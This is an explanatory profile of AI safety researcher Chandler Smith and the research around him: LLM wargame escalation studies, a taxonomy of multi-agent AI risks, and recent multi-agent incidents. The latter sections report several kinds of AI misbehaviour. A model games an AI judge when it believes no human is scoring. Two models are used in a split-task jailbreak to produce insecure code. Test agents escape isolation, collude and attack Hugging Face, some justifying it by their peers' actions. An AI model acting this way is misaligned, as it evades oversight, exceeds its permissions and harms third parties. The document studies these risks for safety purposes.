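# Chandler Smith on multi-agent AI risks and escalation by language models in wargames

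## Who is Chandler Smith, and what does he study?

Chandler Smith is an AI safety researcher who studies what happens when AI systems interact. He is a doctoral student in engineering science at the University of Oxford. Since at least December 2024, he has also worked at or been affiliated with the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI systems.

Smith's public work consists mainly of three co-authored papers, though his share in them differs a good deal. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) examines whether language models escalate conflicts when they control fictional nations in a wargame. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the ways in which groups of interacting AI agents can fail. *Evaluating Generalization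 Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that measured how well AI agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

### The basic ideas

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. For example, a chatbot that turns rough notes into a polite letter to a landlord uses an LLM. An LLM can also choose actions if a program gives it a situation and a list of options and treats its reply as the decision.

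An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions. In Smith's field it is usually an LLM plus the code around it, which can store memories, do sums and pass the model's choices on to other software. For example, an agent asked to get someone to Leeds for under £40 would search for trains, compare fares and buy the ticket, whereas a chatbot would only answer questions about which trains run.

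A multi-agent system contains several agents whose actions affect one another. For example, if a seller's agent and a buyer's agent bargain over a used bicycle, the price depends on both, so you would learn little about it by testing the seller's agent alone. Hammond and colleagues wrote that such systems were still relatively rare in early 2025, but were already used for tasks ranging from trading million-dollar assets to recommending actions to commanders in battle.

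The bicycle sale is also a mixed-motive setting, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Smith and colleagues based one of their test environments on a group of friends choosing a pub. The friends all want to end up in the same place, but each has a favourite. They say that tests of AI agents have mostly used either fully competitive games or cooperation with a fixed partner, and have missed the settings in between, where cooperation and self-interest both matter.

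The Cooperative AI Foundation uses "cooperative intelligence" for the skills that promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, and concedes that a full definition needs more research. Smith and colleagues define it more exactly, starting from the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They add that the agent must also succeed with a wide range of partners and reach its goals through mutual gains. For example, an office temp who joins a new team every month, and soon finds shift swaps that suit both sides each time, shows cooperative intelligence. Getting on well with one old friend is much weaker evidence of it. An agent that gives way to everybody doesn't qualify, because a mutual gain has to benefit the agent too.

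### Career

The earliest job listed in Smith's biographies is at Dimagi, which makes software for health programmes. He worked there as an engineer on global health and the response to COVID-19. He also took a master's degree in computer science at Northeastern University, his listed affiliation on the January 2024 wargame paper.

He moved into AI safety research through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors. There he worked on multi-agent safety with Jesse Clifton, who has held posts at the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation, and is now a trustee of the foundation. Clifton is also a co-author of both the 2025 report and the contest paper.

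By January 2025 Smith was a research engineer at the Cooperative AI Foundation, as he wrote in its *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. He had a grant from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, to study the security of multi-agent systems, steganography (hiding messages inside innocent-looking ones) and AI control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to get round its overseers). He was also consulting on AI, multi-agent systems and the infrastructure they run on for In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that looks for technology useful to US intelligence agencies.

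The same announcement named him one of 16 doctoral fellows in the foundation's first cohort, which drew 177 applications. Staff and outside experts judged the proposals. Two of the other fellows, Marwa Abdulhai and Sumeet Motwani, have written papers with him.

In November 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Chandler Smith* described him as an incoming doctoral student at Oxford. By September 2026, when he listed his roles on the Foresight Institute's page *Chandler Smith*, he had started his DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) in the Torr Vision Group, a computer vision and machine learning laboratory. His advisers are Philip Torr, who leads the group, and Christian Schroeder de Witt, who works on multi-agent security. He was also a student researcher on the Discovery team at Google DeepMind, a research analyst at the Cooperative AI Foundation and a research affiliate of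 the governance initiative.

He may no longer hold the analyst post. In November 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation listed him as an affiliate, not as staff, though its programme for a seminar he gave that month still included the foundation among his affiliations.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

Much of Smith's work has come out of the Cooperative AI Foundation. According to OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation*, it registered as a charity in England and Wales in December 2022, and in 2024 it had an income of about £2.4 million and spent about £1.7 million. Its main backer is Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder that committed $15 million and where Clifton now works as a grantmaking officer. The foundation makes research grants, funds doctoral fellowships, and runs workshops and online seminars. In 2026 it joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research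 agency ARIA, with support from Google.org, in setting up a $10 million fund for research on the risks of large populations of interacting agents.

Together with Google DeepMind, it also sponsored the contest that Smith wrote up. So Smith has worked for both sponsors, which is relevant to his and his co-authors' argument that the field needs more research of this kind.

The foundation's staff acknowledge that the skills agents need for cooperation can also be used to do harm. An agent that understands others well can cooperate with them better but also deceive them better, and the ability to make binding promises is just as useful for making binding threats. The foundation therefore wants to fund what it calls differential progress, meaning research that advances skills that raise everyone's welfare faster than it advances skills that are equally useful for manipulation or coercion. Whether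 a project meets that test is a matter of judgement, and it is difficult to judge for general improvements in capability.

In *MALT*, Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024) trained three copies of a small language model to reason as a team, in which one drafts an answer, another criticises the draft and the last rewrites it. On a benchmark of hard mathematics questions, the trained team got 57.25% right, compared with 53.5% for the same team without the training and 49.5% for one untrained copy answering alone. This work is about making multi-agent systems more capable. The researchers also suggest safety uses, such as training the critic to catch unsafe output, but did not test them.

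### What he sets out to show

Smith writes in his Foresight Institute biography that as AI systems become more autonomous and more connected, they bring "risks that extend beyond the safety of any individual system". He describes his research as understanding, measuring and mitigating those risks. He has used nearly the same words since January 2025, though he has dropped "unprecedented" from his description of the risks.

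Hammond and colleagues supply the reasoning that Smith's short biography leaves out. Even if every agent does exactly what its owner wants, agents whose owners want different things can still come into conflict, and making any one agent more obedient will not prevent it. Two lawyers, for example, may each serve a client perfectly and together put both clients through a ruinous lawsuit. Mistakes can build up in a similar way, because an error rate that is tolerable in one system may not be tolerable once many systems pass their output to one another.

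This is why Smith lists measuring as well as mitigating. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact in use. From such tests alone, a developer cannot tell how often groups of agents fail, or whether a proposed remedy makes the failures rarer. Rivera and colleagues scored the severity of simulated nations' actions in the wargame study, and Smith and colleagues scored how far agents achieved mutual gains in the contest.

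On 5 November 2026, Smith and Qi Guo, a research engineer at the Cooperative AI Foundation, gave a seminar on AI agents' ability to persuade, deceive and coerce each other. Guo had outlined the project in April at Shocklab, a research group at the University of Cape Town. The concern is that someone could instruct one agent to pursue a harmful goal, and that agent could talk others into helping, combining their abilities. The proposed test places agents in pairs, gives them realistic software tools and simulated consequences, and measures persuasion, deception, coercion and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training). Guo's abstract credits the foundation as a partner but does not mention Smith, so Smith's part in the design is unclear.

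### How far the papers speak for him

Other people named Chandler Smith publish in mathematics and engineering, and author databases merge their records with his. The papers discussed here can safely be attributed to him based on their listed affiliations and co-authors. The wargame paper lists him at Northeastern, where he took his master's degree, and two of his co-authors on it, Anka Reuel and Max Lamparth, also contributed to the 2025 report. MALT and the 2025 report list him at the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the contest paper lists him at both the foundation and Oxford. Both of his doctoral advisers co-authored MALT.

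Smith is fifth of six authors on the wargame paper. The paper lists the first three, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and Reuel, as equal contributors, which in machine learning usually means that they did most of the work. The last author, Jacquelyn Schneider, is a wargaming specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Smith shares responsibility for the results, but the order of names doesn't suggest that the study was his idea or that its policy recommendations are his in particular.

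Smith is listed seventh of 44 authors on the 2025 report. Hammond and colleagues grouped the names by size of contribution and ordered each group alphabetically. Smith is one of six organisers, who are listed directly after the lead author, and his surname puts him last among them. The only task credited to him in the note on roles is that he "helped edit the overall report". Other people led the individual sections. Clifton, for example, co-led the one on conflict. Hammond and colleagues also warn that, with so many authors, authorship does not mean endorsement of every claim. The report is therefore good evidence of the outlook Smith works within, but not of his views on any particular point.

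Of the three papers, the contest paper is the closest to a statement of Smith's own. He is its first author, and it is about measuring how agents behave towards one another, the subject he names in his biographies. But it has 17 other authors, several of them from Google DeepMind, which publishes Concordia, the simulation software used for the contest.

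## Do language models escalate conflicts in simulated wargames?

In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Defense was testing five LLMs as military planners in a simulated conflict. Rivera and colleagues, including Smith, studied how such models behave when no human checks their choices. They presented an early version at a workshop in 2023 and published the full study in 2024. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the study now matters mainly for its method and the debate it started.

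### How the wargame worked

Rivera and colleagues created eight fictional nations, named after colours and loosely based on real countries, and gave some of them conflicting goals. Orange, for example, wants its historic borders back by any available means, including war, and Red doesn't recognise Pink's independence. In each simulation, one language model played all eight nations, each as a separate agent.

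Each simulation lasted 14 turns, and each turn represented one day. Every turn began with a briefing on the nations, their past actions and the latest changes in measures such as GDP and military capacity. Each agent wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning, then chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade deals and peace talks to invasions and nuclear strikes. It could also send any number of messages. Only nations with nuclear weapons could use them, but developing them was one of the 27 actions.

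The program then revealed all the agents' choices at once and adjusted each nation's figures by fixed amounts. A second model, always GPT-3.5, wrote a summary of the consequences, which went into the next day's briefing. The instructions told the agents that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention that this was a simulation.

The team ran each of three starting scenarios ten times with each of five models, for a total of 150 simulations. The neutral scenario began without any incident, though the nations still had their conflicting goals. In the second, Orange had just invaded Purple, and in the third, Blue had found malware on its military bases and suspected Green. Four of the models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama-2-Chat) had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers people prefer. The fifth,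 GPT-4-Base, was a base model, meaning OpenAI had not trained it further to follow instructions or behave safely.

### The escalation score

Escalation is a move to more severe action in a conflict, for example from threats to violence or from conventional to nuclear force. To measure it, the team sorted the 27 actions into six levels of severity and gave each level a weight.

| Level | Examples | Weight |
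|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | Peace talks, disarmament, trade deals | −2 |
| Status quo | Waiting, sending a message | 0 |
| Posturing | Building up forces, forming an alliance | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | Public criticism, cyberattack on infrastructure | 12 |
| Violent escalation | Blockade, invasion | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | Tactical strike, full nuclear attack | 60 |

The weights follow the formula 2^x − 4, where x is the level from 1 to 6. The doubling makes the step from conventional to nuclear force the largest, and subtracting 4 gives de-escalation a negative weight. The agents were not shown the weights.

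A nation's escalation score for a turn is the sum of the weights of its actions, and the team averaged this over the eight nations. This average can be higher for a turn without any attacks than for a turn with a nuclear strike. Suppose one nation opens peace talks (−2), builds up its forces (4) and launches a nuclear strike (60), for a score of 62. If the other seven nations each form one alliance, they score 4 each, and the average is (62 + 28) ÷ 8 = 11.25. If all eight nations instead make three posturing moves and none attacks, each scores 12, so the average is 12.

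### What the models did

Something similar happened in the real results. These are the figures for the neutral scenario:

| Model | Average escalation score | Violent actions, non-nuclear | Nuclear actions | Nuclear actions per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 0.03% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.44 | 2.58% | 0.20% | 0.4 |
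| GPT-4-Base | 19.10 | 5.65% | 7.08% | 20.4 |

Llama-2-Chat has the lowest average escalation score in the table, yet it sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored more than twice as high without taking any violent actions. The score adds up actions, and GPT-4 took roughly three times as many as Llama-2-Chat. The paper's counts imply that well over half of GPT-4's score came from posturing.

Nuclear strikes made up only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions. But each simulation contained hundreds of actions, so this amounts to more than one nuclear strike every two simulated weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none in any of the three scenarios.

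GPT-4-Base launched about 20 nuclear attacks per simulation, but this is probably weak evidence about its strategy. Two of the 27 available actions are nuclear, so an agent picking at random would choose one 7.4% of the time, and the model did so 7.08% of the time. It chose other violent actions less often than chance would predict. Its written reasoning was often nonsense, and once it recited the opening of *Star Wars*. Before one full nuclear attack it wrote, "I just want to have peace in the world." Rivera and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons probably don't reliably explain its actions. They reported this model's results separately because nobody would deploy it as it was, but noted that people can remove the safety training from other models fairly easily.

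All five models had a positive average score on the first turn, which the team calls initial escalation. A positive score is easy to reach, since forming one alliance and holding one round of peace talks is enough. It is less clear whether the models kept escalating. Average scores were higher on day 14 than on day 1 for every model in every scenario, but most of these differences were not statistically significant. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4's average rose from 4.85 to 10.80 by day 8 and then fell back to 5.75. Among the RLHF-trained models, GPT-3.5 showed the clearest rise, from 10.15 to 26.02. The paper calls this a 256% increase, but it is a 156% increase, because the final score is 256% of the first.

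Military capacity rose steadily for all models in all scenarios, even though nations could choose to disarm, which improved their reputation and stability. Rivera and colleagues interpret this as an arms race. Each round of rearmament cost a nation only 0.1% of its GDP in the simulation.

Their most worrying finding was that the models escalated suddenly. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the average escalation score jumped by more than 50% in a single turn several times. Claude 2.0 had far fewer such jumps. The team found no reliable pattern behind them and argued that this makes safeguards hard to design, because setting a limit just short of dangerous escalation requires predicting when it will happen.

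I think this is the right thing to worry about, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence on averages.

The team judged the jumps unpredictable after reading through the runs, and did not try to forecast them. Not every jump is alarming, because five acts of public criticism add as much to the eight-nation average as one nuclear strike (7.5). GPT-4 took no violent actions in the neutral scenario, so its jumps there came from milder actions that happened to occur close together.

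### Why did they escalate?

Rivera and colleagues' main hypothesis, which they did not test, is that the models escalated because of what they were trained on. Scholars of international relations write far more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and the models probably learned from that literature. The team also suspects that the models equated military spending with security. Some of the extreme actions may be partly noise, because the models ran at a fairly high temperature, which makes their output more random.

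The instructions could also have caused the escalation. To test this, the team reran the neutral scenario with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0, making seven separate changes. In one version the agents couldn't send messages, in another they had no goals, and in a third they were told that it was all a simulation with no effect on human lives. None of the changes shifted any model's average score significantly, though with ten runs per version the test could easily have missed a modest effect. But GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions when it had no goals, so the clashing goals explain some of its worst behaviour.

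The team advised against using LLMs for high-stakes military and diplomatic decisions until researchers understand them better. They also warned analysts against predicting real events from games like this one. They thought governments were more likely to use models as advisers than to let them act alone, but feared that busy officials would come to approve the advice with little thought. The wargame included no human officials, so it can't show how often that would happen. Finally, they proposed pausing a simulation just before a possible escalation and rerunning that moment many times to see whether the model makes the same choice.

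### Are people any more restrained?

The wargame had no human players to compare the models with. Two of its researchers, Max Lamparth and Jacquelyn Schneider, also worked on *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which compared models with human players. In that study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, were asked to advise the US president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating whole teams. The game had 21 possible actions over two moves. Before the second move, an AI-controlled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

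GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9, so the more capable models were less like the humans. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so the differences did not all favour war, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did.

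In another exercise set in the Taiwan Strait, the humans kept trying to escalate while the AI played defensively, according to *Artificial Instinct*, a report from George Mason University's National Security Institute. This result goes against the 2024 study, but the report still found the AI too unreliable to settle whether governments could safely use such systems.

So it's far from clear that models are more warlike than people. These comparisons are weaker evidence about sudden escalation, because in the game that Lamparth and colleagues used, a team's first move did not affect the situation it faced in the second, so two sides could not keep escalating in response to each other.

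### Can better instructions fix it?

The most direct challenge came from *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), by Elbaum and Panter of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. They reused the 2024 design with the neutral scenario and a small model, Mistral 7B, and tried fixes that need no technical skill. They ran each version ten times.

With the temperature at 1.0, the average score was 6.37. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 cut the score to 3.33. Keeping the temperature at 1.0 but telling the agents to think about de-escalation in their private reasoning cut the score to 2.76, a fall of 57%, and reduced nuclear actions from 0.08 per nation to zero. Giving the agents a short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature, since governments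 will use them anyway and can learn to use them well.

They chose Mistral 7B as a hard test, expecting a model with little safety training to escalate more than the earlier ones, but it didn't. Its starting average of 6.37 was below GPT-4's 9.78 and less than a third of GPT-3.5's 20.87. Ten runs without a nuclear strike are weak evidence about rare disasters. Even if each run had a one-in-four chance of a strike, all ten would be free of strikes about 6% of the time.

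The fixes partly address the worry about unpredictability. Runs were more alike at the lowest temperature, with scores ranging from about 1 to 5, compared with about 1 to 12 before. But Elbaum and Panter did not report whether sudden jumps within a run became rarer. Low temperature also makes a model repeat itself almost by definition, so this consistency doesn't show what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried. Scores still climbed during the game, reaching about 6.5 on the last day even with the de-escalation instruction.

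Instructions can also backfire. Lamparth and colleagues tested the effect of adding the president's three priorities to the briefing: protecting American service members, limiting damage to the fleet and avoiding escalation with China, in that order. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often with the priorities than without them. A user can't assume that writing "avoid escalation" into a briefing will make the model more cautious, particularly if the briefing also asks for other things.

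### Do newer models still escalate?

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested models several generations newer: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

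In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, happening only three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulates accidents escalated it to all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

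These numbers look far worse than those from 2024, but the two games had very different rules. In Payne's game, the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright, so any player trying to win had a reason to escalate. But the rules can't explain everything, because the three models behaved differently under them. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%.

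This suggests that deadlines cause some of the sudden escalation, and that a model that seems restrained may change abruptly when it is about to run out of time. Its opponents did not predict the change. In one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces on the same turn that GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. The explanation is still tentative because there were only 21 games, and because the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

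*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is the closest thing to the rerun experiment that Rivera and colleagues proposed. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, five times each. In the questions about crises, the model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of these prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

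That is the strongest evidence so far that the unpredictability is real and persists in models newer than those of 2023. But it comes from single questions, not from a conflict that unfolds over time. Jensen and colleagues also set the temperature at 1, and a lower setting might well have made the answers steadier. They had no human answers for comparison, and experts may also change their minds when asked twice.

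Each of the eight models recommended actually using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. That includes GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's games with a deadline. A game gives a model many more chances to launch than a single question does, but the contrast still suggests that how much a model escalates depends heavily on its situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency doesn't guarantee restraint.

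## What can go wrong when many AI agents interact?

In the wargames, a model's behavior depended heavily on its rivals and the rules. More generally, Hammond and colleagues' central claim is that AI agents that are each safe alone can still cause harm together.

An experiment by Jones and colleagues shows how two models can do harm together that neither could reliably do alone. Claude 3 Opus was capable and had strict safeguards, while a jailbroken copy of Llama 2 70B was less capable but more willing to do harm. Working alone, each model produced the requested insecure code less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts of the job to the capable model and the rest to the weaker one, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. This is a case of misuse, since a person split up the job. The weaker model was safe on its own only because it was incompetent,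 but testing either model alone would still have missed the danger.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents", even when a single organisation sets up and controls them all. The agents can still pass errors to one another or fail to coordinate.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

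Hammond and colleagues sort failures by asking whether the agents share a goal and whether we want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to cooperate. In an experiment for the report, one copy of GPT-3.5 was trained to follow the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another was trained to pull over to the left, under the Indian rules the researchers used. Together they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. This result was almost guaranteed, because the two had learned opposite rules and couldn't agree on a side first. But each would have acted correctly among drivers who followed the same rules it did.

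Conflict happens when agents have partly different goals and fail to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues count any such outcome as conflict if it could have been better for one agent without being worse for another, so the term covers overfishing as well as war. They cite a test in which 15 language models managed shared resources, such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models prevented a collapse only 54% of the time.

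Collusion happens when agents cooperate although we want them to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. This is indirect evidence of collusion, because no agreement was observed. Algorithms can collude without anyone planning it, since they can learn by themselves that keeping prices high is profitable.

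The three failures call for different remedies. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating, but conflict and collusion may get worse because they result from the agents' goals, not a lack of skill. *Institutional AI* (2026) distinguishes them more sharply, treating only miscoordination as a "proper failure" that common standards and better error handling can fix. On this view, agents will collude or fight whenever it benefits them, whatever their safety training. That prediction is too strong for language models, whose behaviour varies a good deal under the same incentives, as Payne's wargames showed.

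### The seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven risk factors, meaning mechanisms that can lead to these failures.

Information asymmetries arise when one agent knows something that another doesn't. A seller's agent may know that a used car is sound, but if the buyer's agent can't check, it may refuse a fair price, and both sides miss out on a good deal. Smarter agents won't necessarily solve this, because each still has a reason to withhold information.

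Destabilising dynamics are feedback loops and other instabilities among agents that keep adjusting to each other. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until both had priced a biology textbook at $24 million. A more serious case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

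Agents that can't make promises that others trust miss out on deals that would help both sides. But agents that can make binding commitments can also make threats that nobody may be able to call off. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system, for example, was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated.

Emergent agency means a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. For example, a termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. Emergent agency is the only risk factor whose chapter has no case study, and Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of it speculative.

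Multi-agent security covers attacks that use several agents or exploit the connections between them. In another of the report's experiments, a small model that had read about ways to trick language models wrote film reviews to be scored. It tried to manipulate the score in 4% of cases when it believed the judge was another model, and never when it believed the judge was human. This matters because many plans for making AI safe rely on one model to check another.

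Network effects are changes in a group's behaviour that come from how its members are connected. To show how errors spread, the team had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 used the new text to answer ten factual questions about the original. Accuracy fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which an editor checking a single rewrite might well accept. The experiment doesn't separate false statements from missing ones, though, and a humorous version may simply leave out a date.

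Malicious content can spread quickly among interacting agents. Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which one doctored image spread through simulated networks of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed to compromise a network grew with the logarithm of its size, so making it ten times larger added only a fixed number of steps. Networks are also fragile when most agents run on the same few models, because a flaw in one model can make every agent running on it fail at once.

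Selection pressures determine which kinds of agent survive. Developers train and copy the agents that perform well, and users abandon the others. If performing well means beating rivals, deceitful or aggressive agents may spread without anyone wanting them to. Vallinder and Hughes tested this with a repeated game in which being selfish benefits an individual agent, even though the group does better when agents cooperate. Each new generation of agents could inherit strategies that had worked for the previous one.

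Populations of Claude agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%. Only the GPT-4 decline looks like selection reducing cooperation. The differences between models may be due more to how developers trained them than to selection, which would be good news because developers can change how they train models.

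### How the report uses the wargame study

The wargame study is one of the report's 13 case studies. Hammond and colleagues list it under conflict, with destabilising dynamics as the risk factor, and cite it as evidence that a neutral starting point did not prevent arms races and aggressive strategies. They don't mention that most of the increases in escalation during the games were not statistically significant. They also say other research often finds models more aggressive than humans in military simulations, but the study they cite, by Lamparth and colleagues, had mixed results. In a footnote, they add that sufficiently reliable AI systems could be better than people at avoiding needless escalation.

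Smith worked on the wargame, but the report credits him only with editing. Clifton led the conflict chapter with Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, and Lamparth and Reuel contributed to it. Hammond led the chapter on collusion, Jakob Foerster led the one on miscoordination, and Schroeder de Witt led the one on security.

### What should be done?

Hammond and colleagues group their recommendations under evaluation, mitigation and collaboration.

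They want developers to test how well agents cooperate, and whether groups of agents can manipulate people, collude or bypass safeguards that work on each agent alone. They also want researchers to check how well simulations predict what happens in real use. Competing companies would have to cooperate on some of these tests, since their agents will interact in the real world, but commercial secrecy makes this harder. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva wrote that no framework yet required or enabled laboratories to test their agents against each other's. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded the essay.

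Suggested mitigations include secure rules for how agents communicate, ways for agents to reward each other for cooperating, and designs that let agents inspect one another's code. Some of these were far from ready. For example, methods for getting agents to reward cooperation had worked only in fairly simple games, and nobody had transferred them to agents built on language models.

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested one approach to secure interaction in a simulated town whose inhabitants all ran on the Grok model. When the software blocked crimes such as theft and arson before they took effect, no crimes occurred. Punishing offenders afterwards didn't change their behaviour. This result may not generalise, because one agent received almost all the punishments in one of the studies.

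In another version, the agents belonged to three organisations. When one organisation ran the central system and cheated, 71 crimes by its own agents got through, compared with none when all three organisations checked a shared record for themselves. Two of the researchers helped design the record-keeping system that performed so well. The system can only block actions that someone has thought to forbid, and it can't detect lies in permitted messages.

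Hammond and colleagues call for collaboration so that AI researchers can learn from people who already deal with similar problems. Financial regulators, for example, use automatic trading halts to stop crashes. Lawyers would need to work out who is liable when several agents together cause harm and no single one is clearly at fault.

### Does the taxonomy hold up?

Hammond and colleagues call their risk factors "neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive", and eight of the 13 case studies involve two of them. A single war, for instance, could start because of secret information, grow through feedback and continue because neither side trusts the other. The overlap is fine for a checklist, but anyone who counted incidents by risk factor would count many of them twice.

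The three failure modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) are not a complete list of what can go wrong. Five of the case studies, including the flash crash, fall under none of them, though no case study falls under more than one. Hammond and colleagues explain that the failure modes only cover agents that competently pursue their goals. They discuss incompetence and vulnerability to attack under the risk factors.

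A sceptic could also say that many of these risks are just single-agent failures repeated. Hammond and colleagues try to exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system. But their rewriting experiment arguably doesn't meet this criterion, because one model could introduce the same errors by rewriting an article eight times. Jones and colleagues' experiment with two models meets it more clearly, because the models together did something that neither could do alone.

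Other researchers sort the risks differently. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) has categories including communication, coalitions and shared resources. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, start from who governs the agents: one organisation, several organisations with agreed rules, or nobody in particular. Their classification is probably more useful to a company that wants to know which risks it can control by itself, but sorting by goals is better for explaining why the agents fail.

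### Have these risks now appeared?

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the taxonomy in February 2025, stated that most of these dynamics had "not yet emerged". That claim was out of date by the summer of 2026.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse the records, so the broad picture is more certain than the details.

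This was collusion in the report's sense, because the agents cooperated where nobody wanted them to. It is also the best evidence against the idea that groups only repeat the failures of their members. METR found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The case is close to the example of emergent agency that Hammond and colleagues lacked, but it doesn't show that the group had a goal of its own.

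Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) that safety often doesn't carry over from individual agents to groups. He pointed out that some of the OpenAI agents justified joining the attack by noting that their peers were already doing it. But he thought most agents that found the others were probably already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the group made an existing fault worse rather than creating it. He also cited a result from Anthropic that supports the sceptics, in which groups of agents found about as many software flaws as single agents did for the same amount of computation. He expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where speed counts and one agent's discovery can help another.

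Anderson's second lesson is that copies of a model can go wrong together. If something in a shared workplace, such as a file they all read, triggers bad behaviour in one copy, it may also do so in the others. He therefore recommends using different models as monitors, ideally from different model families. The incident makes the concern in the report about networks of similar agents more concrete.

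Anderson also predicts that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, because an agent with a big goal has more reason to recruit help. This is the weakest of his lessons. The OpenAI agents stuck to the modest goal of passing their test, and he calls the evidence mixed.

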